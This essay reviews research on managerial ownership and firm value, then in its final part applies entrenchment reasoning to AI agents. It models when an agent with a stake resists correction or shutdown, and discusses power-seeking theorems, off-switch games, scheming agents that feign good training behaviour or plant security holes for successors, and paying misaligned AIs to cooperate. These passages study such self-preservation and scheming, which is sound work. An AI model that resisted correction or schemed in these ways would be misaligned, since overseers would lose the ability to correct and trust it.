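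The fall in firm value above a 29% stake must also rest on few chief executives, because the sample comes from the same database that Coles and colleagues used, where the median stake was only 13.7% even in the top tenth. In their published version, Kim and Lu say value falls among these executives both because they are entrenched and because they avoid risk. Strong outside discipline could limit either problem, so finding the fall only where discipline is weak does not show which of the two is responsible.

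## Replications on wider samples, 2018 to 2026

Most earlier samples came from lists of large, established companies, such as the Fortune 500, or from databases that follow the main share indexes. In 1995, Stacey Kole compared sources of ownership data and pointed to firm size as a possible reason for the conflicting estimates. According to a literature survey by Basu and colleagues, she still found that, in the firms from the 1988 study, value rose significantly with managerial ownership up to 5% and fell significantly from 5% to 25%. This suggested that the disagreement came more from the choice of firms than from errors in the ownership data. A proper test required data on thousands of small companies over many years.

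For *Why are Firms with More Managerial Ownership Worth Less?* (2018), Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues built a large dataset of managerial ownership. American companies report the combined stake of their officers and directors in the proxy statement, but the table's wording and layout vary. For filings from 2004 on, the researchers wrote a program that searched for 66 variants of the relevant line. Its figures had a correlation of 0.98 with those in a hand-collected commercial dataset. With earlier data added, they had 56,903 yearly observations of 8,049 firms from 1988 to 2015, excluding banks, utilities and dual-class companies. The version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2021 has the same main conclusions.

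### A falling line with a hump inside it

Across all these firms, Q falls as insider ownership rises, with a linear slope of −0.30 when ownership is measured as a fraction. At that slope, Q is 0.078 higher for a firm at the 25th percentile of insider ownership (4%) than for one at the 75th (30%), a difference of about 4% of the average firm's Q.

The picture changes when the sample includes only the 500 largest firms by sales. These are the slopes with the 1988 turning points:

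| Insider ownership | All firms | 500 largest firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | −1.74 | 0.89 |
| 5–25% | −0.73 | 0.53 |
| Over 25% | 0.02 | −0.81 |

All the estimates except the 0.02 are statistically significant. A quadratic gives a similar contrast. For all firms, the curve is lowest at 46% ownership. Insiders own more than half the shares in only about a tenth of these firms, so nearly the whole sample is on the downward-sloping side. For the 500 largest firms, the curve rises to a peak near 25% and then falls.

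This hump looks like McConnell and Servaes's single curve, not the 1988 zigzag. But at its peak, Q is only 0.09 above its level at zero ownership, compared with 0.30 and 0.58 in McConnell and Servaes's two samples.

The hump is the less secure of the two findings. Fabisik and colleagues obtained the estimates above by running a separate regression for each year and averaging the results. When they put all the years into one regression, the quadratic for the 500 largest firms kept its shape, but neither of its terms was significant, and the slope below 5% turned negative. They also tried the actual Fortune 500, but had half as many observations after removing financial and dual-class companies, and most of the estimates were insignificant.

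The negative relation across all firms held up better. It remained when Fabisik and colleagues used the logarithm of Q, a version of Q that counts intangible assets in the denominator, or a method that gives less weight to extreme values. They describe the relation as very robust from 1995 onwards, so it may have been weaker in the years closest to the early studies.

### Who gets to sell

Fabisik and colleagues explain why firm value falls as managerial ownership rises, when Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts the opposite. Their explanation starts when a company lists on the stock market. Its insiders usually own a large part of it then, because a private company has few other owners. Most want to own less, since they have too much of their wealth in one place. Whether they can reduce their stakes depends on liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its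 price.

In a hypothetical example, two founders each own 40% of their company and want to reduce their stake to 20%. The first company has done well and is worth $1 billion, with $10 million of its shares traded each day. If the founder's sales make up a tenth of the trading, selling $200 million of stock takes 200 trading days, less than a year. The second company has struggled and is worth $50 million, with only $50,000 of its shares traded each day. At the same pace, its founder needs 2,000 trading days, or about eight years, to sell $10 million of stock. Three years after the companies listed, a researcher would find a high Q and a 20% insider stake at the first, and a low Q and a stake still above 30% at the second.

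In this example, insiders' stakes have no effect on how anyone manages the firm. Success attracts analysts and institutional investors, which makes the shares easier to trade, so insiders sell. That success also raises Q, so both the stakes and Q reflect the firm's past performance.

Demsetz, like Himmelberg and colleagues, assumed that somebody had chosen the manager's stake to suit the firm. The stake in the struggling company may suit nobody, because the founder would rather have sold and shareholders never decided that the company needed a manager with a third of the stock. If many firms are in that position, Coles and colleagues' assumption that observed stakes are optimal fails for them.

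Almost all shares in very large firms trade easily, so Fabisik and colleagues expect this distortion to disappear among them and the older pattern to appear. Even without the distortion, the hump among the 500 largest firms may not be causal, since it could still come from differences in productivity, as in Coles and colleagues' model.

### Past liquidity and past growth

To test their account, Fabisik and colleagues used two measures of how hard a stock is to trade. The first is the average over a year's trading days of

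size of the day's price change / dollar value of the day's trading

A stock that moves 2% on $200,000 of trading scores a hundred times as high as one that moves 2% on $20 million. The second measure relies mainly on how often the price does not change. When trading is expensive, minor news is not worth acting on, so the price stays the same.

They then calculated the fraction of its listed life, going back as far as 1963, that each firm had spent among the most liquid quarter of American stocks. In the quarter of the sample with the lowest fractions, Q fell as ownership rose under all four combinations of measure and regression method. In the quarter with the highest fractions, the negative relation was absent, but a significant hump appeared under only one combination, and it peaked at 57% ownership, far from the 25% among the largest firms. The split therefore supports the explanation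 for the negative relation better than it supports the return of the hump. It also overlaps with the split by size, since large companies have the most liquid shares.

Insiders owned less of firms whose shares had been easy to trade. Other things equal, insider stakes were 11 to 13 percentage points lower in firms that had always been in the most liquid quarter of firms than in those that had never been in it, a big difference given that the median stake was 12%.

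Another test uses the fall in insider ownership since the firm's listing, or since the firm first appeared in the data. A fall of 20 percentage points went with a Q about 0.07 higher, and about 0.11 higher among firms that the researchers could follow from their listing. If owning less weakened managers' incentives and no other factor were involved, Q should have been lower. However, the test adds less than it seems to, because for a given starting stake a larger fall means a smaller stake today, and the main regressions had already found that small stakes go with high value.

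The link to past success is more informative. Firms that had often ranked in the top quarter for sales growth had more liquid shares and a higher Q. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure of past growth was associated with a Q 0.157 higher, twice the difference in Q between insider stakes of 30% and 4%. The results for past profitability were mixed. By one of the two measures, firms with a history of poor returns on assets had shares that were easier to trade than those of similar firms, the reverse of what the account predicts. Fabisik and colleagues suspect this is because poor returns are closely correlated with two of their control variables, debt and a low share price.

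The 2018 version does not report a regression of Q on both ownership and past growth. That regression would test the central claim by showing how much of the negative slope disappears when firms with the same history are compared.

### Two changes in trading rules

Insider ownership could reduce liquidity, because insiders who keep their shares leave fewer for others to trade. To separate this from any effect of liquidity on ownership, Fabisik and colleagues studied two occasions when outside events made trading cheaper.

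In 1997, regulators changed the rules for handling orders on the Nasdaq exchange, where weak competition between dealers had kept trading expensive. Trading costs then fell more on Nasdaq than on the New York and American exchanges. Over the following years, insider ownership fell by about 1.5 percentage points more at Nasdaq companies than at those on the other two exchanges. Ownership in the two groups had not begun to diverge in the year before the reform, which suggests that the fall did not just continue an earlier trend.

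But the comparison runs to 2000, so it includes the technology boom, when many Nasdaq share prices soared. Insiders may have sold because prices were high, not because trading was cheap. The yearly estimates do not rule this out. The extra fall was an insignificant 0.5 points in the year of the reform and an only marginally significant 0.8 points in the next. Much of the 1.5 points must have come later, as the boom went on.

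The other change came in 2001, when American exchanges finished moving from prices in fractions of a dollar to prices in cents, which cut the smallest price step from 6.25 cents to one cent. This narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices most for large, heavily traded companies, so Fabisik and colleagues compared the largest third of firms with the smallest third. Insider ownership fell by 1.4 points more at the large firms in the year of the change, but the two groups did not differ significantly over the next three years. Large and small firms also fared differently as the boom collapsed, which complicates the comparison. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by excluding companies worth less than $100 million, and found a similar, slightly smaller effect.

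Both results suggest that easier trading leads insiders to sell some shares. The effects are small compared with the 4% to 30% range of insider ownership that covers half of all firms, but a single rule change is also minor compared with a decade in which a company's shares hardly trade. The tests support the idea that liquidity affects ownership, but they don't examine whether ownership then affects firm value, as measured by Q.

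### Four studies on new data

Basu and colleagues addressed the same puzzle by repeating four well-known regressions from earlier studies, first on firms like those originally studied and then on their full sample. They collected ownership figures by hand for nearly every eligible American company in 2004, 2009 and 2014, which gave 7,706 yearly observations, and combined each with financial data for that year and the years on either side.

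| Original study | Firms like the original ones | Full sample |
|---|---|---|
| Morck and colleagues | Flat up to 25%, then falls | Falls up to 25%, then flat |
| McConnell and Servaes | Weak hump | Nearly flat |
| Agrawal and Knoeber (1996) | Weak hump | Falls, then rises from 45% |
| Himmelberg and colleagues | Usually no significant relation | Falls, then rises from 45% |

They could not reproduce the zigzag that Morck and colleagues reported in 1988. Among Fortune 500 firms at the end of 2003, Q did not rise significantly as ownership increased to 5%, nor did it fall significantly between 5% and 25%. Above 25%, Q fell significantly, whereas Morck and colleagues had found a rise.

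Randall Morck supplied the original data, and Basu and colleagues could identify 331 of the 371 firms in a modern database. For those firms, the 1980 figures gave largely the same zigzag pattern, though with weaker significance for the officers' holdings. Using the modern definition of Q made little difference. The 1980 pattern was therefore not the result of an arithmetical error in 1988, although it was missing from a similar list of companies 23 years later.

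Basu and colleagues also split the 331 firms by whether they still existed as separate companies in 2003. The rise and fall of Q with officers' stakes came almost entirely from the 191 that had disappeared, though with so few firms the slopes were not significant. They suggest that these firms produced the original finding. But Q also rose very steeply with outside directors' stakes among the 140 survivors, which does not fit that explanation. Many of the firms that disappeared were also taken over, often at a premium, rather than failing, so it remains unclear how survival is related to the curve.

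The results of the McConnell and Servaes rerun depended heavily on how firm size was measured. With size in dollars, as in the 1990 paper, the full sample showed almost no relation between ownership and Q. When Basu and colleagues used the logarithm of size, the hump among *Value Line* firms became clearer, while the full sample showed a shallow valley. A few giant companies dominate the dollar measure, which hardly distinguishes a firm with $50 million of assets from one with $500 million. Since size is closely related to both Q and ownership, controlling for it poorly leaves much of the distortion in place.

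Himmelberg and colleagues had used a random sample of firms, so Basu and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 398 firms each from the larger two-thirds of their data. In 63% of these samples, neither term of the quadratic was significant, yet there was a clear valley in both the full sample and the larger two-thirds. A study of about 400 firms could therefore easily miss a relation that existed in the population. This gives some support to Zhou's view that the 1999 null result was weak evidence of no relation. However, Zhou's complaint was about fixed effects, and the valley is the opposite of the shape Morck and colleagues were looking for.

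With Himmelberg and colleagues' control variables, the full-sample curve has coefficients of −1.02 on ownership and 1.14 on its square. Fabisik and colleagues used the same controls and got −1.01 and 1.10. The two teams' samples share many companies, so the results are not independent, but the teams collected their data separately and selected firms and years differently. The downward slope is therefore unlikely to result from either team's data processing.

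### How groups combine into a curve

Basu and colleagues also drew curves without assuming their shape in advance. They fitted a small regression around each level of ownership, using mainly the firms near that level. Without controls, Q rose until insiders owned about 20%, fell until they owned 85%, and then rose again.

They then sorted the firms by size into three equal groups, and none of the groups had this shape. Q mostly fell with ownership among the large firms and among the small ones, and mostly rose among the medium-sized ones. The overall hump appeared because different groups are most common in different parts of the graph. Insiders own less than 5% of the shares in 60% of the largest firms but in only 7.5% of the smallest. The left end of the curve therefore consists mostly of large firms, which tend to have a low Q. Further right, there are more medium-sized firms with a higher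 Q, so the curve rises. At high ownership, small firms with a falling Q are the most common, so the curve falls.

Among large companies, those with higher insider stakes were generally worth less. A reader who saw only the overall curve might miss this and advise a large company to raise its insiders' stake from 2% to 20%.

Once Basu and colleagues allowed for size within the regression, the overall curve reversed. Q now fell until insiders owned about 65% and rose after that. These are the shapes for some of the narrower groups, again allowing for size:

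| Group of firms | How Q changes as ownership rises |
|---|---|
| Smallest third | Falls to 68%, then rises |
| Largest third | Falls to 80%, then rises |
| Most recently listed third | Falls to 50%, then rises |
| Longest listed third | Falls throughout |
| Outside the main S&P indexes | Falls to 60%, then rises |
| In the main S&P indexes | No clear pattern |
| Few institutional shareholders | Falls to 45%, then rises |
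| Many institutional shareholders | No clear pattern |

These differences are smaller than they look. Fewer than 2% of the largest firms have insider ownership above 80%, so for practical purposes Q falls throughout that group as well. Basu and colleagues read the shapes from graphs, which they admit is partly subjective, and did not test whether the curves differ significantly. They describe the pattern for index firms as unclear in one place and as roughly a hump in another.

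With size held constant, the closest remaining match to the early results is a rough hump-shaped relation between managerial ownership and firm value among index firms. Fabisik and colleagues found this hump in the 500 largest firms, but it does not appear in the largest third of firms, which is too broad a group. The classic pattern thus seems limited to a small part of the stock market.

Most researchers had also studied that small part. In their survey of 49 studies of American firms, Basu and colleagues found that most used lists such as the Fortune 500, the S&P 500 or *Value Line*, or the pay database ExecuComp. When dozens of studies examine much the same companies, their agreement is little evidence about the rest. ExecuComp also adds earlier years for some firms after the fact, and a 2018 study by Stuart Gillan and others found that this can distort the size and even the shape of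 the estimated relation. Coles and colleagues used this database, as did Kim and Lu.

### Owners who sell at the listing

If insiders sell when their company does well, a simple comparison will make large stakes look worse than they are. Larrain, Roosenboom and colleagues (2023), in *Ownership Concentration and Firm Value*, tried to remove this bias by studying 1,172 companies as they listed in 19 European countries between 1990 and 2013. Each company's largest shareholder was a manager, director, founder or family. These owners held about half of the company before the listing, and their stakes fell by 13 percentage points on average, far more than insiders' stakes usually change in a year.

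In an ordinary regression, firms whose owner kept a stake ten percentage points larger had a Q about 3.3% higher over the next few years. Q did not peak and then fall as the stake grew, and it rose most steeply above 50%.

Larrain and colleagues used the return on the national share index in the three months before the listing as an instrument. Owners sell more when the market has just risen, but a good quarter for the whole market should have little direct effect on one company's value two years later. When the prior return was one standard deviation higher, owners reduced their stakes by an extra 0.83 points, and Q later fell by nearly a tenth of its standard deviation.

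Their checks on the instrument are better than most in this literature. Market returns from three to six months before the listing, or in the three months after it, predicted neither the owner's sales nor later value. The researchers also examined 973 listings in which the main shareholder was a bank, a venture capital fund, another company or the state. Those shareholders did not sell more after a rising market, and the value of their companies was unrelated to the earlier market return. If a rising market harmed new companies other than through the owner's sales, it should have harmed these too.

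The size of the effect is hard to believe, however. Q averaged 3.69 with a standard deviation of 3.49, so the estimate implies a loss of about 9% of value when an owner gives up less than one percentage point. At that rate, the average reduction of 13 points would wipe out most of a company's value.

Part of the effect may be arithmetic, because ten of the 13 points came from issuing new shares. This brings cash into the company, and a euro of cash adds only a euro to both the top and the bottom of Q. Suppose a firm without debt has assets of €100 million and a market value of €369 million, and the owner holds half. To reduce the owner's stake by 0.83 points, the firm must issue about €6.2 million of new shares. If the cash is worth its face value, Q drops from 3.69 to 375.2 divided by 106.2, or 3.53. This drop is nearly half of the estimated loss, without any change in how the owner behaves.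 In the ordinary regression, the effect of reducing the stake also came from new shares, while owners' sales of existing shares had no significant effect.

Larrain and colleagues also found that companies grew more slowly after larger reductions in the owner's stake, which suggests that owners with smaller stakes put less into expansion. This fits Jensen and Meckling's worry about managers who stop looking for new ventures. The study supports the existence of an alignment effect, but probably not the size it estimates. It provides little evidence about entrenchment, because most of these owners were firmly in control before and after the listing.

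### Britain, South Africa, Vietnam and China

In Britain, Davies, Hillier and McColgan (2005) fitted a much more flexible curve than the American studies had, with powers of ownership up to the fifth. Such a curve can turn four times, and theirs had two humps. They argued that the disciplines on a manager change several times as the stake grows. But extra turns always allow a closer fit, and these are as hard to explain as Hermalin and Weisbach's fourth segment. Davies and his colleagues also found that ownership and value affect each other, which contradicts the American simultaneous-equation studies, where only value affected ownership.

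Recent results from other countries are inconsistent. Naidu, Peerbhai and McCullough (2025), in *Ownership structure and firm performance*, studied 267 companies on the Johannesburg stock exchange from 2004 to 2021. Where managers owned more, the return on shareholders' equity was higher but Q was lower. Naidu and colleagues see a risk of entrenchment in this, but entrenched managers who waste money should also lower the return on equity. The selling account fits at least as well, since managers may have kept large stakes in profitable companies that the market never valued highly. The study uses earlier values of the same variables as instruments, so it has the same weakness that Himmelberg and colleagues saw in Hermalin and Weisbach's approach.

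Nguyen and Phi (2026), in *Do Ownership Types Matter for Firm Value?*, studied 280 firms in Vietnam from 2017 to 2024 and found that value was slightly higher where chief executives owned more. They found a hump for foreign shareholders' stakes but not for managers'. In the South African study, return on equity also showed a hump only for foreign ownership. Foreign investors do not usually hold the top jobs, so a hump need not result from managers protecting themselves.

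The Chinese evidence is closest to that of Fabisik and colleagues. Zhang and Liu, in *The effect of managerial ownership on corporate value*, found that among companies listed in mainland China from 2008 to 2019, Q was lower where managers owned more. The relation was clearer in small firms and in those whose shares were hard to trade. Many of these companies are managed by their founders, who also start with large stakes. The study compares firms and does not test whether ownership causes lower Q, but it shows the same pattern in a market with different rules and investors.

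### One curve for all firms

The wider samples refute the idea that a single curve, with one best level of insider ownership, describes listed companies in general. For a company with $1 billion of assets whose insiders' stake rises from 10% to 20%, Fabisik and colleagues' quadratic for all firms implies a loss of $67 million, and their quadratic for the 500 largest implies a gain of $29 million. The sign still depends on the sample, but the amounts are much smaller than in the early estimates for the same change, which ran from a loss of $160 million to a gain of $180 million.

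Insiders' difficulty in selling their shares explains the falling line better than their voting power does. On the year-by-year estimates, the line is steepest below 5% ownership, where insiders have too few votes to protect anyone, and flat above 25%, where votes begin to matter. The line is therefore not stronger evidence of entrenchment, and it does not show that giving managers more shares would lower a firm's value. The 2003 tax cut and the European listings come closer to isolating a change in incentives, and both point to a gain in value.

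The direct evidence on entrenchment also still holds, because it does not depend on the shape of the curve relating ownership to firm value. Takeover bids, dismissals and dual-class shares show what managers can do with votes, regardless of how they got them. A founder who owns 30% of a struggling company only because nobody would buy the shares can still use all of those votes to stay in charge.

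## Could a growing stake lead an AI agent to resist correction? The theoretical argument

A founder with enough votes can refuse to leave, and one who loses the job anyway still owns the shares. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step, can also have a stake in the outcome. The people responsible for it sometimes need to correct it by stopping, replacing, retraining or redirecting it. An agent with a larger stake might be more inclined to resist.

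No published work appears to apply managerial entrenchment to AI agents, though some comes close. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* considers whether economists' models of the agency problem can help judge how plausible particular AI risks are. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) liken a person overseeing a robot to a company overseeing an employee. Neither paper covers whether a bigger stake could first help and then harm, so the argument has to draw on work about other questions.

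### What a stake could be

An AI agent's stake could be a reward that depends on long-term results. Developers train many agents by scoring what they do and reinforcing the behavior that scores well. They might score a coding agent on whether its software still works a year later, as well as whether it passes today's tests. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to ownership. Economists treat property rights as a way of setting someone's reward, so giving an AI "property rights" in an activity can mean rewarding it with whatever the activity finally earns. If the developer replaces the agent after six months, the scoring normally stops and the stake ends. The developer could also keep crediting the old agent with the results, much as a dismissed manager keeps the shares, but in either case the score gives the agent no power over anyone.

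A stake could also be a goal that the agent acquired in training, which may differ from the reward. Suppose the coding agent learns to aim for the software's success, whoever maintains it. Shutting the agent down does not end that stake, because another agent can carry on the work. Retraining might end it, because the retrained agent may work towards something that has no value under the old goal. Such a goal can give the agent a reason to seek power, even though it provides none by itself.

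Money, computing capacity or other property that the agent controls is the closest equivalent to a manager's block of shares. The agent can use it to pay for help, legal protection or extra copies of itself, and can keep it after being corrected only if people allow that.

| Stake | After correction | Power it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for distant results | Usually ends | None directly |
| Goal that reaches beyond the task | Can survive shutdown, may not survive retraining | None directly |
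| Money and resources | Depends on what the agent may keep | Whatever they can buy |

The dual-class studies linked harm to votes and benefit to cash-flow rights. An AI agent's reward or goal is like a share without a vote, and its resources are like ordinary shares. But an agent's stake and power can grow separately, because it may also hold passwords, permissions or skills that make it hard to stop, just as some founders were secure for reasons that had little to do with their shares.

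### When resisting pays

The following model is the author's illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agent puts a weight s, between 0 and 1, on some outcome. It expects the outcome to be worth 100 if it continues and 90 if people correct it. Resisting always works but costs the agent 4, perhaps in effort taken from its other aims. It resists when

s × (100 − 90) > 4

which means when s exceeds 0.4. If correction also cancels the agent's stake, the outcome counts for nothing to it afterwards. The condition becomes s × 100 > 4, and the threshold falls to 0.04.

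There are cases in between. If the agent keeps a fraction k of its stake after correction, it resists when s × (100 − 90k) > 4:

| Part of the stake it keeps | Resists when s is above |
|---|---|
| All | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.21 |
| Half | 0.07 |
| None | 0.04 |

Losing a tenth of the stake nearly halves the threshold. How much an agent loses by accepting correction may therefore matter more than the size of its initial stake.

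Now suppose the agent expects correction to improve the outcome from 100 to 110. If it keeps its stake after correction, it never resists, however large s is. If correction cancels the stake, it still resists when s is above 0.04.

This agent has no job that it values separately from its stake, so the stake is its only reason to resist. That makes it different from the manager who becomes willing to leave as their stake grows. It is more like the manager who believes a successor would ruin the company, because the 100 and the 90 are only its own estimates.

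The model also assumes that resistance succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, an agent that would keep its stake if corrected resists when s × p × 10 > 4. At p = 0.3 this never happens, because s would have to be above 1. If the stake consists of resources that give the agent power, p might rise with s. In the simplest case, where p equals s, the agent resists when 10s² > 4, which puts the threshold at 0.63. If correction takes the resources away, the condition becomes 100s² > 4 and the threshold falls to 0.2.

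### A reason to defer

In all these cases the agent trusts its own estimates, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that aims to do what is best for a human and is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can take some action at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait; or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Say the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows what is good for them will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −10, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7. In general, the gain from waiting is

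E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is what the action is worth to the human, π(U) is the chance that the human allows it, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. In the example the gain is 7 − 4 = 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human the gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Being switched off is then useful evidence that the action was a mistake. A switch that lightning might trip at random would carry no such evidence, and the robot would have no reason to preserve it.

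A larger stake in what the human wants does not weaken this result. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves waiting the best choice. But if the robot also gains a benefit b of its own whenever the action goes ahead, acting at once is worth 4 + b and waiting is worth 0.7 × (10 + b). Acting at once is then better when b is above 10, which is the size of the harm that the human is trying to prevent. This benefit is the counterpart of a private benefit of control.

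### Where deference breaks down

The human may also make the wrong call. If this happens with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e in the example, and the robot goes ahead without asking once e is above 30%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, that threshold falls to 5%. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers only as long as the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be, so a robot that is certain defers only to a human who never errs.

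Sometimes that is the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong behaves the same way. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π′ measures how much more readily the human approves an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain (σ²), and less when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad (μ). *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular model of human error, and finds that for any beliefs the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

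Other objections concern what each side knows. In the original game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant and lets each side see only part of the situation. A robot that has seen evidence the human lacks may expect even a perfectly rational human to stop a good action.

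The agent's uncertainty also has to be of the right kind. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites a 2017 result by Ryan Carey that an agent can still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the argument for deference does not apply to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention as mere interference. An agent with a trained goal of its own could easily fit that description, because it may be unsure what people want but not consider that relevant to what it should do.

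Designers can't solve the problem by making agents as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies defers more but is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to correction. In the threshold model, this would mean crediting a corrected agent with the full 100, so that it gains nothing by resisting and loses 4. The credit works like the severance payment that persuades a manager to leave. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes agents that are indifferent to how long society takes to discover and correct their faults, and so have no reason to delay it. But the credit has to be accurate, because the agent will still resist if it is too small and will gain by provoking a correction if it is too large.

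### Far-sighted agents and power

These models all start from an agent with particular aims. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for what most possible aims would have in common. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states, each giving some reward. They defined a state's power as, roughly, the average reward an agent could collect from there across many possible reward functions.

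Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or continue and settle in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and continuing is better in the other four. If continuing leads to nine states instead of two, shutdown is best only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues applied this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught leads to one final state and staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

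This version of the result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, so the rewards they collect along the way do not matter. Turner and colleagues also proved a version for agents that discount the future at any rate, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. Both versions assume that the agent sees everything relevant and always chooses optimally. The claim that very far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at others' expense is a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues say their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

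In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that, under conditions that look harmless, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Some agents would make sacrifices to prevent the press and others to cause it.

Patience fits easily into the threshold model. Suppose continuing is worth 1 more than correction in every period, and the agent values each period at γ times the one before. The total difference is 1/(1 − γ), so an agent that keeps its stake resists when

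s / (1 − γ) > 4

With γ = 0.9, the difference is 10 and the threshold is 0.4, as before. With γ = 0.99, the difference is 100 and the threshold drops to 0.04. Looking ten times as far ahead has the same effect as losing the whole stake to correction. An agent's stake can grow because the agent puts more weight on an outcome or because it counts more of the future.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that such results show much about real systems, because counting reward functions is informative only if training could easily have produced any of them. He gives the example of someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values this person places on the two acts would produce a robber, but that doesn't make it mere luck that this person isn't one. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that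 designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the choices. Thorstad's example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same arithmetic, most reward functions now favour going there. If that arithmetic reliably predicts behaviour, developers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. But the number of states doesn't reliably predict what a sensible agent would do if such an agent would see that all those states are much the same.

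In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad adds that an agent may prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop when someone asks it to, just as a dog that would like to eat something disgusting may drop it on command. The request also gives the agent information, since people who urgently ask it to stop probably have a reason. In the threshold model, this information lowers the 100 that the agent expects from continuing, perhaps to below 90.

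Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Resisting an ordinary correction requires much less, since an agent can care a good deal about people and still think its developers are wrong about a software project. His objections do show that the theorems can't supply the numbers the threshold model needs, because they describe what many conceivable goals would favour, while the weight s depends on which goals training produces.

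### Goals that outlast the episode

Developers usually score an agent over a limited period of activity, called an episode. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines how a trained agent might develop goals that extend beyond the episode. Training that rewards working software might produce an agent that aims for working software in general, because the scoring didn't limit the goal to the episode. An agent that understands its training might also try to score well to protect a long-term goal. If that strategy works, training could strengthen the goal along with the behavior that earns good scores.

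Training also tends to weaken long-term goals, because an agent that sacrifices today's score for results next year scores worse. This pressure disappears once the agent sees high scores as the best way to reach its long-term goal. It then behaves well during training because it has a stake in what comes later, and developers who look only at the scores can't distinguish it from an agent that cares about the task.

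Carlsmith considers cases in which an agent's goal doesn't depend on its survival. One system might plant a security hole that helps a later one escape, expecting the later system to use some of the resulting power for the first system's goals. Replacing the first system would then leave its stake intact, but that would not make the system safe to correct. In the threshold model, an agent that keeps its stake resists correction less only because it expects to be nearly as well off afterward. If it expects this because a successor will take power, people gain nothing from its cooperation.

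### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Several proposals would deliberately give AI systems a stake. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests paying misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with what people want, to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. An "early schemer" secretly works against its developers but is too weak to have much chance of taking over. According to the proposal, it should also expect more capable successors to make it obsolete, so it has few good alternatives to a deal.

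Suppose such a system values a takeover at 100 and has a 1% chance of achieving one, so the attempt is worth 1 to it. A promised payment worth 5 is better if the system thinks people are more than 20% likely to keep the promise. A later system with a 10% chance of success would turn down the same payment even if it were certain to receive it, because the attempt would be worth 10. Such deals are therefore most useful before AI systems become powerful.

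Twenty per cent may still be hard to reach. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what an AI system sees and remembers, so the system has trouble telling a real offer from a test. A comment on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* warns that AI companies cannot come close to guaranteeing long-term promises, since nobody knows which companies will have the resources to keep them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that people can complete and the AI can verify in the near term. Prompt payment in full also leaves the system with no outstanding claim to protect.

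Owning property would give an AI agent a more lasting stake. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", legal entities through which AI systems would hold resources. Dissolving the A-corp would count as shutting the AI down, even if copies of the underlying model still existed. Researchers could then test a precisely defined form of shutdown, though the paper acknowledges that a system might also care about its existence apart from the A-corp.

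The case for property is that a system with something to lose responds to penalties. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an AI that doesn't care about people and needs zinc that they own. Suppose stealing the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and buying it is worth 7. A 20% chance of a penalty of 20 lowers the value of stealing to 6, so the AI buys. The argument assumes that the AI is too weak to escape the penalty.

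*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that fines and prison mean little to agents that don't value money or freedom, but that designing agents to value these things could create new problems. An agent that values its own money may have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown.

The threshold model suggests that an AI's incentive to resist correction depends on when people take away its property. If they dissolve an A-corp whenever they need to correct the AI behind it, correction cancels the stake, and the threshold for resistance falls from 0.4 to 0.04. If they confiscate property only for misconduct and let a corrected system keep the rest, the threshold stays at 0.4 and the penalty still deters theft. But the system would then keep whatever power its property brings. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*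 (2022), Carlsmith warns that misaligned systems with long-term goals will probably have reasons to keep increasing their power if people end up sharing power with them.

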